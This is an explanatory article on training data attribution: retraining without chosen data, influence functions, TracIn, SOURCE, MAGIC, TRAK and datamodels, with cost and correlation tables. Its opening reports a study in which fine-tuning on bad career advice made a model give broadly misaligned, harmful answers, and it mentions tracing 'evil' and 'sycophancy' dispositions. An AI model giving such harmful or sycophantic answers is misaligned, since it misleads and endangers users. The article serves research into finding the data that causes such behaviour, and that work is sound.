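# Retraining without chosen data as the test of training data attribution

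## What retraining without chosen data tells us

Training data attribution is research into which training examples made a model behave as it does. A language model is made up of a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes them a little at a time so that the model does better on the examples it sees. Nobody can tell by looking at the trained weights which example was responsible for what, so an attribution method gives each training example an attribution score, a number that estimates how much the example contributed to something the model does.

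Most of the field defines a training point's contribution counterfactually. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's prediction would change if a given training point had not been there. Statisticians working on regression in the 1970s and 1980s were already asking how far a fitted line moves when one data point is removed. A survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, shows a single outlier turning a line almost at right angles to the trend in the rest of the data. The direct way to measure the effect of training data is to delete it, train again and compare the predictions.

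In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an openly published language model, by continuing its training on a small specialised data set of 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked the model 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers (how to put out a pan of burning oil, what it would do as ruler of the world), and had a second language model judge the answers. Before fine-tuning, the judge found more than 95% of the answers acceptable. Afterwards, it marked about 45% as misaligned, meaning at odds with human values. Researchers call this spread from narrow bad training to broad bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

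Reading the 5,900 examples doesn't help much to identify which caused the behavior, because they all look like plausible causes. WildGuard, a classifier that flags harmful text, rated every one of them unsafe.

### The experiment in symbols

D is the full training set, and S is any subset of it. The query is the input or set of inputs on which the model's behaviour needs explaining, here the 44 questions. The measured output is the number a researcher records from the model for that query. Paulo and colleagues use the share of answers that the judge scored below 3 on a scale from 0 to 9. For an image classifier, the measured output is often the margin by which the right label outscores the others.

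The last ingredient is the seed, the setting that fixes the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order in which the examples arrive. Two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the measured output of one run as

f(S, seed) = F(S) + noise

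where F(S) is the average of f over all seeds for the same subset. The noise is whatever the particular seed added or took away, and by construction it averages to zero. The effect of a group of examples G is then F(D) − F(D without G). If the measured output is a misalignment rate, a positive difference means that the group pushed the rate up.

Researchers usually aim at F(S), the average, because the output of a single run also depends on luck, sometimes heavily. Vary and colleagues trained models on hundreds of random halves of a data set, many times each, and measured the ratio of the variance due to the seed to the variance due to the choice of half. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, the ratio was 3.43 for the median query, so changing the seed moved the output more than changing the training half did. For two language models, BERT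 on a question-answering task and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. Part of the gap probably comes from the starting point. The image classifier began from random weights, whereas both language models began from pretrained weights, and for GPT-2 the seed controlled only the order of the data and dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). This is a guess, because the three settings also differ in many other ways.

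Averaging over R seeds divides the noise variance by R. With five seeds, a common choice, the image classifier's noise would still be about 0.7 times as large as the signal.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution should target the whole distribution of outputs over training runs, not just the average. In their small regression example, the point whose removal changed the distribution most was not the one whose removal moved the average most. Removing the first point shifted the average only modestly but made the retrained models' outputs differ far more from one another. This could matter a good deal for safety, because a data set that yields a dangerous model in one run out of twenty can still look safe on average.

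F(D) describes what a data set tends to produce, but a company with a misbehaving chatbot has one particular model to explain. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, point out that the linear datamodeling score, the most common measure of attribution methods, cannot evaluate an attribution for one specific trained model. The same holds for any test that averages over fresh retrainings. The average is the more useful target for someone who wants to repair the data before the next training run, but it is only a stand-in for what someone needs to know to explain one odd answer from an existing model.

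### One example, a random half, a chosen group

Leave-one-out retraining removes a single example and keeps the rest. It shows whether that example mattered given all the others, so it can miss the effect of examples that teach the same thing. Suppose five of the bad-advice examples recommend, in different words, quitting a job without notice. The model can still learn this from four of them, so removing any one has almost no effect, while removing all five may have a large one. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the effect of a coherent group is often larger than the sum of its members' separate effects.

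Leave-subset-out retraining removes many examples at once, and what it can show depends on how the researcher picks them. In one version, the researcher trains a model on each of many random halves of the data and records how the measured output varies. This is mainly a way to test attribution scores. If the scores are good, their sum over each half should predict which halves give high outputs and which give low ones. The method is also efficient, since each run leaves out half the examples and so gives a little information about all of them. But each model trains on only half the data, and an example may matter more there than in the full set, which has more near-duplicates to make up for its absence.

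In the other version, the researcher removes a group for a reason, such as the 20% of examples that an estimator ranks as most influential. This comes closest to what a developer wants to know, which is whether the behaviour would weaken without that data. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces an attribution method of that name, reports experiments of this kind and warns that when the number of passes through the data stays the same, a smaller data set also means fewer training steps, so some of the change has nothing to do with which examples were removed. Comparing groups of equal size controls for this. Paulo and colleagues did so and found that removing a random 20% of the bad advice barely moved the misalignment rate from 45%, while removing the 20% with the highest scores lowered it to about 40%. The results hardly changed when they repeated some of the remaining examples to restore the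 original number of steps.

A result like that is evidence about the group, but it doesn't show that any particular member mattered or that the ranking within the group is right.

### What a matched run holds fixed

A matched run is a training run identical to another except for one deliberate difference, here in the data. Matching runs takes some care because deleting an example normally shifts later examples into different batches (the small groups of examples that a model processes together), so the runs differ in many other small ways.

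The leave-one-out experiment in *LoRIF* illustrates what matching involves. The researchers trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text. For each seed, the full-data run and the runs with one sequence missing shared the same starting weights, order of examples and division into batches of eight. Removing a sequence shrank its batch to seven and left the other batches unchanged. The researchers also turned off dropout and made the computation deterministic. Any difference between the full-data run and a leave-one-out run with the same seed therefore came from the missing sequence.

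One matched pair of runs still isn't enough. Removing the sequence changes training slightly differently under different seeds, so its effect under one seed may not be its effect under another. Vary and colleagues, who reused the same seeds across subsets in their GPT-2 experiment, separate a seed's effect into an offset common to all subsets and a part that depends on the subset. Matching seeds cancels the common offset when subsets are compared, but dealing with the other part requires repeating the comparison under more seeds.

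Retraining supports a causal claim in the same way as any controlled experiment. If two runs differ only in the data, and the outputs differ on average over many seeds, the data caused the difference. Reading the training set can't support such a claim, because an example may resemble the behaviour without having produced it. For 1,000 questions to OLMo 3 7B, *LoRIF* retrieved training examples in several ways and had a language model rate how relevant the top example looked, from 1 to 5. Examples picked for similarity of the model's internal representations scored 2.83, while those picked by LoGRA, an older method that uses gradients (the directions in which each example pushes the weights), scored 2.49. *LoRIF* then gave the model one extra training step on the retrieved examples and measured how much more probable its answer became. The examples picked for similarity scored 0.144 and LoGRA's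 scored 0.546. One extra step is a much weaker test than retraining, but it is an intervention, and the relevance ratings did not predict its results.

Retraining without chosen data assumes that the model's behaviour does not affect the data it trains on. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with learners whose behaviour affects the data they receive later. For these learners, removing an early example also changes the later ones, so "the same run minus one example" is no longer simple to define. Fine-tuning on a fixed list of bad advice avoids this difficulty.

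### Counting the runs

Retraining without chosen data takes a lot of compute. Measuring the leave-one-out effect of each of n examples takes n + 1 training runs, one without each example and one on the full set. The 5,900 pieces of bad advice would need 5,901 runs. With the 12 seeds per condition that Paulo and colleagues used in their own experiments (four initialisations times three shuffles of the data), the count becomes 70,812.

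Twelve seeds would be far too few to measure the effect of a single example. The standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one example's leave-one-out effect to within a standard deviation of σ requires training at least on the order of 1/σ² models, and doing so for all n examples in the training set requires at least on the order of n/σ².

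Removing the 1,180 highest-scored examples lowered the misalignment rate by about 5 percentage points, or about 0.004 points per example if the effect is spread evenly. If the seed alone moves the rate by one percentage point from run to run, reducing the error in one example's estimated effect to the size of the effect itself would take about (1/0.004)², or 62,500, runs. The effect is surely not spread evenly, and matched seeds would cancel some of the noise. But an example with ten times the average effect would still need some 600 runs, and thousands of other examples would remain to be tested.

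So researchers economise. They remove half the data, or a large group, or they try only a few single examples on a small model.

| Experiment | Data removed | Seeds | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 300 random halves | 40 | 12,000 |
| Vary and colleagues, GPT-2 | 400 random halves | 20 | 8,000 |
| *LoRIF*, GPT-2 | 50 single examples, plus a full-data run | 50 | 2,550 |
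| Paulo and colleagues, one filtering condition | one chosen group | 12 | 12 |

The 2,550 runs in the third row cover 50 of 1,024 sequences. Covering all 1,024 would have taken 51,250 runs, even though the model has only 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. In 2017, Koh and Liang called retraining for each removed point "prohibitively slow" and proposed estimating the result from the gradients of a trained model. Most of the estimators in use today that need little compute are based on that proposal or work in a similar way.

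### One answer or a disposition

Much of the attribution literature explains single outputs, such as why a model gave an image a certain label or a sentence a certain probability. Some work instead traces dispositions, which are general tendencies that show across many prompts, such as giving harmful advice. Paulo and colleagues trace one disposition, and *Concept Influence* (2026) traces two, "evil" and "sycophancy", in fine-tuned models.

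A researcher still trains with and without the data as before, but measures something different at the end. This measurement is noisier. Paulo and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 44 questions, or 440 in all. If each answer were an independent draw with a 45% chance of being misaligned, the measured rate would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points from the sampling of answers alone. A shift of two points would then be common, and one of four points would not be rare. This noise is easy to reduce, since asking the same model more questions takes far less compute than training another model.

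For the estimators that take little compute, the change is larger. They need a measured output with a gradient, and a judge's verdict on generated text has none, so the researcher has to substitute another quantity, and the choice can decide the result. One test in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) measured how well methods picked out the training examples responsible for a behaviour, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scored 0.105. Ranking examples by gradient similarity scored 0.296 when the measured output was the margin of the model's answer, but 0.095, no better than guessing, when it was the loss on the whole response.

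This raises two questions. The first is whether attribution scores that take little compute predict the results of retraining without single examples, random halves of the data, and chosen groups. The second is whether a developer who has these scores can skip the matched runs when tracing a disposition.

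## How cheap estimates predict a retraining result

An attribution score predicts the difference from the previous section, F(D) − F(D without G), without retraining the model. A positive score for an example means that it raised the measured output. Most estimators compute the score from the gradients of an already trained model. They differ mainly in how they account for the rest of the training data, because training on the remaining examples would lead to different weights, and the estimator has to predict that change.

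### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example from the gradients and curvature of the loss, without training again. Koh and Liang start from a model whose weights θ minimise R, the average loss over n training examples. At a minimum, each example still pulls the weights in some direction, but the pulls cancel out. If the weight of one example z in the average drops from 1 to 1 − δ, its pull weakens and the minimum moves. The new minimum θ(δ) satisfies

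∇R(θ(δ)) − (δ/n) ∇L(z, θ(δ)) = 0

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. Close to the old minimum, ∇R(θ(δ)) is roughly H(θ(δ) − θ). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Substituting this and dropping terms in δ² gives

θ(δ) − θ ≈ (δ/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Setting δ to 1 removes the example. The measured output f then changes by about its own gradient times the change in the weights, so the score is

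score(z) = −(1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The derivation holds only for a tiny reduction in the example's weight. Using the result at δ = 1 assumes the effect stays linear far from the point where the slope was calculated. The formula works for any differentiable f, including one that measures how far the model's internal activations point along a direction associated with a trait.

The factor ∇L(z, θ) is large for examples that the model fits badly, so outliers tend to get large scores. The factor H⁻¹ accounts for how the other examples constrain the weights. If many of them constrain the weights in the direction that z pulls, the loss curves sharply there and removing z moves the weights very little. Koh and Liang tested the formula without H⁻¹ on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 scored as helpful for recognising a test image of a 7,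 and every image of a 1 scored as harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so neither is the dot product of two images, and the sign of each score depended only on the labels. With H⁻¹ included, many of the 7s scored as harmful.

A small example shows the error in the linear estimate. The model is a single value θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − z)² on each number z. The best fit is the mean, 4. At that value, the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1. If the measured output is θ itself, its gradient is 1, so the score for 10 is −(1/5) × (−6) = 1.2. The influence estimate for the fit without 10 is therefore 4 − 1.2 = 2.8, while the actual mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5.

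The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the full data set. Removing 10 leaves only four fifths of that curvature, so θ moves further than estimated. Dividing 1.2 by 0.8 gives 1.5, the true change. In a set of 5,900 equally weighted numbers, the same error would be about one part in 5,900, so it hardly matters when removing a single example.

It matters a good deal for groups. The number 4 equals the fitted mean, so its gradient and score are both zero. That score is correct for removing 4 alone, since the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is still 4. But the scores for 4 and 10 add up to 1.2, so the estimate for removing both is 2.8, the same as for removing 10 alone.

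| Numbers removed | Influence estimate of the new fit | Actual new fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 4 and 10 | 2.8 | 2 |

Once 10 is gone, the fit is 2.5 and keeping 4 raises it. The summed scores miss this because the score for 4 comes from the full data set, where 4 has no effect on the fit. For a mean, summed scores still rank groups of the same size correctly, because they understate every change by the same factor. They can't compare groups of different sizes. Here they give the same estimate for removing 10 alone and for removing both 10 and 4, though the real results differ by half a point. As Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK*, nearly all attribution methods add scores in this way, either by definition or because they rest on a first-order approximation like this one.

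The derivation also assumes that the weights are at a minimum and that the loss has second derivatives and is strictly convex, so that there is only one minimum and H has an inverse. A mean or a regularised linear classifier meets these conditions, but a neural network generally doesn't. This is part of the reason influence functions often fail to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining for neural networks.

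H is hard to compute directly because it has a row and a column for every weight in the model. For GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, H would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries and take up about 60 petabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang avoid constructing H. They calculate H⁻¹∇f for the query with an iterative method that needs only products of H with a vector, and one such product on one example takes about as long as a gradient. They then take the dot product of the result with the gradient of each training example, so they need to run the iterative method only once per query rather than once per training example. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits trained on 55,000 images, 10 repeats of 5,000 products were enough, so a query took 50,000 products and 55,000 training gradients, but no new training run.

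### Damping and the curvature of a language model

Inverting the curvature of even a small neural network is difficult. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the curvature may be negative in some directions. The loss is also nearly flat in many directions when a network has more weights than its data can determine. Inverting the curvature means dividing by its value in each direction, so values near zero produce very large predicted changes and negative values reverse the sign of the prediction.

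The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, a pull of 1 along a direction with curvature 0.001 moves the weights by about 91 instead of 1,000. Along a direction with curvature 10, damping makes almost no difference. Koh and Liang used this value of λ for a small image network that had not fully converged.

Damping changes what the formula estimates because it penalizes moving away from the trained weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) make this explicit in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, where they replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of the curvature that treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights near their current values and so is never negative. The resulting score approximates the effect of adjusting the trained weights to fit one example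 slightly better or worse, while keeping the weights and the outputs on the other data close to where they were. Retraining from scratch allows much larger changes.

Since G is as large as H, Grosse and colleagues used a compact approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores curvature between weights in different layers, which splits G into one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient of the weight matrix is the product of the layer's input activations a and the gradients s at its outputs. EK-FAC's predecessor, K-FAC, treats a and s as statistically independent, so the block becomes a product of two much smaller matrices, A (the average of a aᵀ) and S (the average of s sᵀ). For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, which has about 2.4 million weights, the exact block would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while A and S together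 have about 10 million.

The eigenvectors of A and S combine into a set of directions in the layer's weight space. K-FAC takes the curvature along each direction from the product of the two matrices. EK-FAC measures it by averaging the squared gradients along that direction, and damping then adds λ to each measured value. Researchers compute all the gradients using labels sampled from the model's own predictions. Using the training labels would give a different matrix that is less suitable as an estimate of curvature.

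These matrices are fitted once and reused for every later query. For a small transformer with about 1.6 million analysed weights, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports 1.17 hours for fitting and 3.6 seconds for the pairwise calculation that follows. An older method based on the few largest eigenvalues took about 120 times as long for the pairwise step.

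Once the curvature has been handled, the training gradients take the most computation. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models of up to 52 billion weights. The largest model previously analysed with influence functions had 300 million. They could compute gradients for only a fraction of the pretraining text. To reduce the computation, they processed dozens of queries in each pass over the data, and in some searches they first selected candidate passages by word overlap with the query. They also included only the weights in the multilayer perceptron layers, not those in the attention layers.

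### Adding up the steps of a training run

Gradient similarity is the simplest of these scores. It ranks training examples by the dot product or cosine between each example's gradient and the gradient of the measured output, both computed at the final weights. This is the influence formula without H⁻¹, so it has the weakness that Koh and Liang found with the 1s and 7s. It requires only one gradient per training example and one per query.

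TracIn leads to nearly the same formula from a different starting point. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follow the loss on a query through training and record how it changes each time the model trains on a given example. One step of gradient descent on z with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L(z, θ), so it changes the measured output by about −η∇f · ∇L(z, θ). Adding these changes over all the steps that used z gives the example's share of everything that happened to the output during training. Nobody wants to save the weights at every step, so the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints:

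score(z) = −Σ η_c ∇f(θ_c) · ∇L(z, θ_c), summed over the checkpoints c

When the measured output is the query's loss, researchers usually flip the sign so that a positive score marks an example that lowered it.

Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the theory behind the sum assumes training on one example at a time with plain gradient descent and no momentum. Real training uses batches, and language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step using a running record of past gradients. The checkpoint formula leaves out this rescaling. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that using gradients from only a few checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

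TracIn's sum doesn't estimate the effect of retraining, even with a checkpoint at every step and plain gradient descent. Suppose training on the five numbers continues from the fit of 4 for another 100 steps, with a learning rate of 0.1 and all five numbers in each batch. At every step, the number 10 pushes the fit up by (0.1/5) × 6 = 0.12, and the other four push it back down by the same amount. TracIn adds up the 100 upward pushes and gives 10 a score of 12. But leaving 10 out of those 100 steps would lower the fit by just under 1.5, because the other four numbers push the fit down less and less as it falls.

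Unrolling corrects for this by letting each push fade. In the example, every step closes a tenth of the gap between the fit and the mean, so ten steps after a push only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of it is left. In a network with batches of B examples, removing z changes the final weights by approximately

Σ (η_k/B) J_k ∇L(z, θ_k), summed over the steps k that used z

where J_k is the product of the matrices (I − η_j H_j) for all the steps j after k, and H_j is the curvature at step j. Over the 100 steps in the example, the fading pushes of the number 10 add up to 1.2, which is the influence function's answer. Over only ten steps, they add up to 0.78 and predict a fit of 3.22. Actually running those ten steps without 10, while still dividing by five, gives 3.15. The influence function's 2.8 is further off because it describes a run that has settled at its new minimum.

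Calculating this exactly means having the weights from every step available. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, put the largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling at 300,000 weights. Their own method, SOURCE, cuts the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and the average curvature as constant within each. It also treats the random variation at different steps as independent. In a direction with curvature σ, the pushes during a segment of K steps then add up to the average gradient, divided by the number of training examples, times

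(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

Where the loss curves sharply, this expression is close to 1/σ, as in an influence function. Where the loss is nearly flat, it is close to ηK, the learning rate added up over all the steps, as in TracIn. For the ten-step run on the five numbers, it predicts a fit of 3.24. Bae and colleagues point out that the expression behaves much like 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK). A shorter run therefore corresponds to heavier damping, and the formula gives a value for λ, which researchers otherwise tune by hand.

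The effect of an early segment fades during later ones, and SOURCE accounts for this by multiplying by exp(−ηKσ) for each later segment. This lets it handle a model trained on one data set and then another, such as a fine-tuned chatbot. An influence function computed on the combined data assumes that the final weights are optimal for both sets, although the model may have partly forgotten the first.

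SOURCE needs the curvature factors and training gradients at every checkpoint. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments, so the calculation took about six times as much compute as EK-FAC influence functions. They also describe a version that averages the weights within each segment and takes three times as much compute as EK-FAC influence functions. Neither version needs a record of when each example appeared, because the formula averages over the possible orders.

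### Differentiating through one run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the same kind of derivative without treating any part of the run as constant. They fix the seed, so that the final model depends only on the training data. Each example's loss gets a weight wᵢ, which is 1 in the real run and would be 0 if the example were missing. The measured output becomes an ordinary function f(w) of n numbers, and its gradient with respect to w, called the metagradient, contains one score for each example. The prediction for any other data set is

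f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ (wᵢ − 1) ∂f/∂wᵢ

Removing a group therefore subtracts the sum of its scores, and a single metagradient yields a prediction for every possible subset.

The calculation runs backwards through training. It begins with the gradient of the measured output at the final weights. For the last training step, it reloads the weights, the optimiser state and the batch used in that step. It works out how much each example in the batch affected the output through that step, then converts the gradient into one with respect to the weights and optimiser state before the step. It repeats this for each earlier step, back to the start of training. Adam's running averages are part of the optimiser state, so the calculation also accounts for their effects, which TracIn's formula can't do.

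Saving the complete state at every step would take far too much storage, so the REPLAY algorithm saves a few states and retrains from the nearest one whenever it needs another. For a run of T steps, the number of saved states grows with log T and the computation is on the order of T + T log T training steps. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that in practice this takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced REPLAY, applied it to models of up to 2 billion weights. MAGIC has also been used outside language and image models, for example in *GUILD* (2026), which estimates how each recorded demonstration affects a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations.

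An exact derivative still gives only a straight-line prediction. If the fit to the five numbers has converged, the exact derivative for 10 is 1.2, and MAGIC predicts 2.8, as the influence function does. MAGIC's advantage in a neural network is that it gets the slope of the line right, so its prediction should be good for small changes to the data and get worse as the researcher removes more.

MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the metagradient only a little. Many standard training routines are not smooth, and finding a smooth version can take some work. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the data from those steps then gets no scores. Long runs can also cause the calculation to fail. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), it overflowed on a full training run of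 a model with 86 million parameters and worked only over short continuations, such as 100 steps from a saved checkpoint. A developer who relied on such continuations would learn only which examples mattered during those steps.

With the seed fixed, the scores describe one particular model. Estimating F(D) means repeating the calculation on several trained models and averaging the predictions.

### TRAK and datamodels

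The curvature is manageable if the gradient vectors have few entries. TRAK shortens them, and its derivation uses logistic regression, a linear classifier for which statisticians have had a good formula for estimating the effect of removing an example since the early 1980s. That formula divides by one minus a term for the removed example's own share of the curvature. This corresponds to the division by 0.8 in the five-number example, which turned 1.2 into the correct 1.5.

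To put a neural network into this form, Park and colleagues use the log-odds of the right answer as the measured output, f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The usual training loss, −log p, then equals log(1 + exp(−f)), the loss of a logistic regression. They then replace f with its linear approximation at the trained weights, which gives a linear classifier whose input for each example is the gradient of f on that example.

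These inputs have as many entries as the network has weights, so the next step is to multiply each by a random matrix that compresses it to k numbers. A result from 1984, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, guarantees that dot products between the gradients stay roughly the same with high probability. With φ(z) for the compressed gradient of an example, Φ for the matrix of all the compressed training gradients, and q for the query, the score is

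score(zᵢ) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ)

The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian but has only k rows and columns. The last factor gives more weight to examples on which the model is unsure of the right answer. Park and colleagues left out the division that corrects for each example's own share of the curvature, because they found it had little effect on the scores.

They then average over several models to reduce differences due to the seed, which makes TRAK an attribution ensemble. Each model trains on a different random subset of the data, which makes the effects of near-duplicates easier to detect. Finally, they shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero, reasoning that a prediction usually depends on only a few training examples. They choose the amount of shrinkage by finding the value that best predicts the outputs of a set of trained models. So TRAK's scores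 depend on a small amount of retraining, even though the method is meant to avoid it.

TRAK approximates a method that relies entirely on retraining. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) train a model on each of many random subsets of the data and record its output on the query. They then fit a linear model, called a datamodel, that predicts the output from a row of ones and zeros marking which examples the subset contains. Each example's coefficient is its score. The method uses no gradients or curvature, and it assumes nothing about how training works except that the examples' effects roughly add up.

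Ilyas and colleagues measure the margin for the right label, because recording only whether the model was right would lose information about its confidence, and a linear fit handles yes-or-no outcomes badly. For CIFAR-10, each query has 50,000 coefficients to estimate. They add a penalty on the size of the coefficients that sets many of them to zero, because most training images hardly affect any one prediction. Even so, they trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. With heavily optimised code, each took 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, and a machine with eight could train 40,000 a day, so all 300,000 would take about a week. They trained 1.5 million more on random tenths.

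"Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data" fits datamodels at several subset sizes because a datamodel describes training sets of the size it was fitted on. For example, suppose the training set is five numbers, 4, 10 and three others that add up to 6, and the model outputs the mean of the numbers it is trained on. A linear model whose coefficients are the numbers divided by 3 predicts the mean of any three of them exactly, including the 2 that remains after removing 4 and 10. But if only 10 is removed, four numbers remain, and the same coefficients predict 3.33 when the mean is 2.5. Adding an intercept would not help, since subsets of a single size contain no information about the effect of changing the size. Using coefficients fitted on random halves to predict the effect of removing a few examples from the full data set therefore assumes that the effects are similar at both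 sizes.

Every one of the 300,000 models is a fresh run, so datamodels estimate F(S) and can't explain one existing model.

### What another query costs

Each score is for one training example and one query, so n examples and m queries require n × m scores. How fast the computation grows with m depends on how much of the work researchers can reuse across queries. The gradient of a training example doesn't depend on the query, so in principle they could compute it once and store it. But the gradient has one entry per trainable weight. For the 5,900 bad-advice examples and a model with 7 billion trainable weights, the stored gradients would take about 165 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Compressed to 4,096 numbers each, they would take about 100 megabytes.

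| Estimator | Training runs | What it stores | Work for one more query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, iterative solver | the existing model | final weights | often thousands of curvature products, plus a gradient for every training example |
| Influence function, EK-FAC | the existing model | final weights and two small matrices per layer with their measured curvatures | one query gradient, plus a pass over the training data unless several queries share it |
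| TracIn | one run | a few checkpoints | the same as EK-FAC at each checkpoint, without the curvature |
| SOURCE | one run | a few checkpoints and curvature factors for each | the same as EK-FAC, with training gradients at each checkpoint |
| MAGIC | one run with a fixed seed | a few saved states, from which it recreates the rest | 3 to 5 times the cost of a training run |
| TRAK | several, on random subsets | compressed training gradients for each model | one compressed query gradient per model |
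| Datamodels | 300,000 for CIFAR-10 at half size | the subsets and the trained models or their outputs | one output from each model, then a regression |

TRAK and datamodels need a lot of computation up front but little for each additional query. Ilyas, Park and colleagues used the same trained models to fit a datamodel for each of CIFAR-10's 60,000 test and training images. The researcher has to keep the trained models or know all the queries in advance, because answering a later query without the models would require training them again.

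MAGIC's backward calculation starts from the gradient of one measured output, so it must be repeated from the last training step for each new output. Ilyas and Engstrom report that a single CIFAR-10 query takes MAGIC 15 minutes on one A100, and takes TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times as long. Since MAGIC's time grows in proportion to the number of queries and the others' times stay roughly constant, its advantage should disappear somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) is an attempt to reduce the computation for many queries by recovering their metagradients together from compressed calculations.

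A query here is a measured output, not a prompt. Scoring each of the 44 questions in the bad-advice experiment separately would require 44 backward calculations with MAGIC, which would take as much compute as 132 to 220 training runs. If the developer instead averaged a differentiable quantity over all 44 questions, such as the log-probability of a set of harmful answers, MAGIC would need only one backward calculation, equivalent to three to five runs. Repeating it for the 12 seeds that Paulo and colleagues used would take the equivalent of 36 to 60 runs, plus the 12 original runs, compared with 70,812 for leave-one-out retraining with the same seeds. The scores would then describe each example's effect on the average, so an example that made one answer much worse and another much better could score near zero.

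## Tests that remove one training example

An influence function predicts the effect of deleting one example, so the obvious check is to delete that example and train again. A researcher does this for a few dozen or a few hundred examples and correlates the predicted changes in the measured output with the real ones. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of changes fit a straight line, while the Spearman correlation compares only their rankings. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when the predictions are no better than chance.

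### From a linear classifier to deep networks

Koh and Liang made this check on a logistic regression model with 7,840 weights, which sorted MNIST handwritten digits into ten classes. They chose a test image that the model misclassified, took the 500 training images with the largest scores for it, and retrained without each in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss matched closely. The theory predicts this, because a regularised linear classifier meets the theory's assumptions.

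Koh and Liang then tried two models that break the assumptions. The first was a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a sharp corner where the second derivative doesn't exist. The influence estimates for it were much too large. When they rounded off the corner for the score calculation only, the correlation with real retraining was 0.95. The second was a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps without fully converging. With damping, the Pearson correlation with real retraining was 0.86 over the 100 most influential training images.

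That last figure comes from a fairly easy test. It covers only the images with the highest scores, and after deleting an image, Koh and Liang continued training from the finished weights for another 30,000 steps instead of retraining the network from scratch. A network trained from the start without the image might have come out differently.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested a wider range of networks. The first tests used small networks trained on Iris, a data set of flower measurements, because the curvature could be calculated exactly for networks that small. For a network of width 5 and depth 1, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The loss of the deeper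 networks curved more sharply, which probably makes a straight-line prediction less accurate.

They also repeated Koh and Liang's experiment on the small convolutional network. With weight decay, the correlations for the 100 top-scored training images ranged from 0.92 down to 0.38, depending on the test image. The correlations fell considerably for 100 training images picked from around the 30th percentile of scores. So even on the network where influence functions had worked, they ranked only the most influential images well.

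For larger networks, Basu and colleagues took two test images per network, the one with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 top-scored training images. The Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay were:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
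| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

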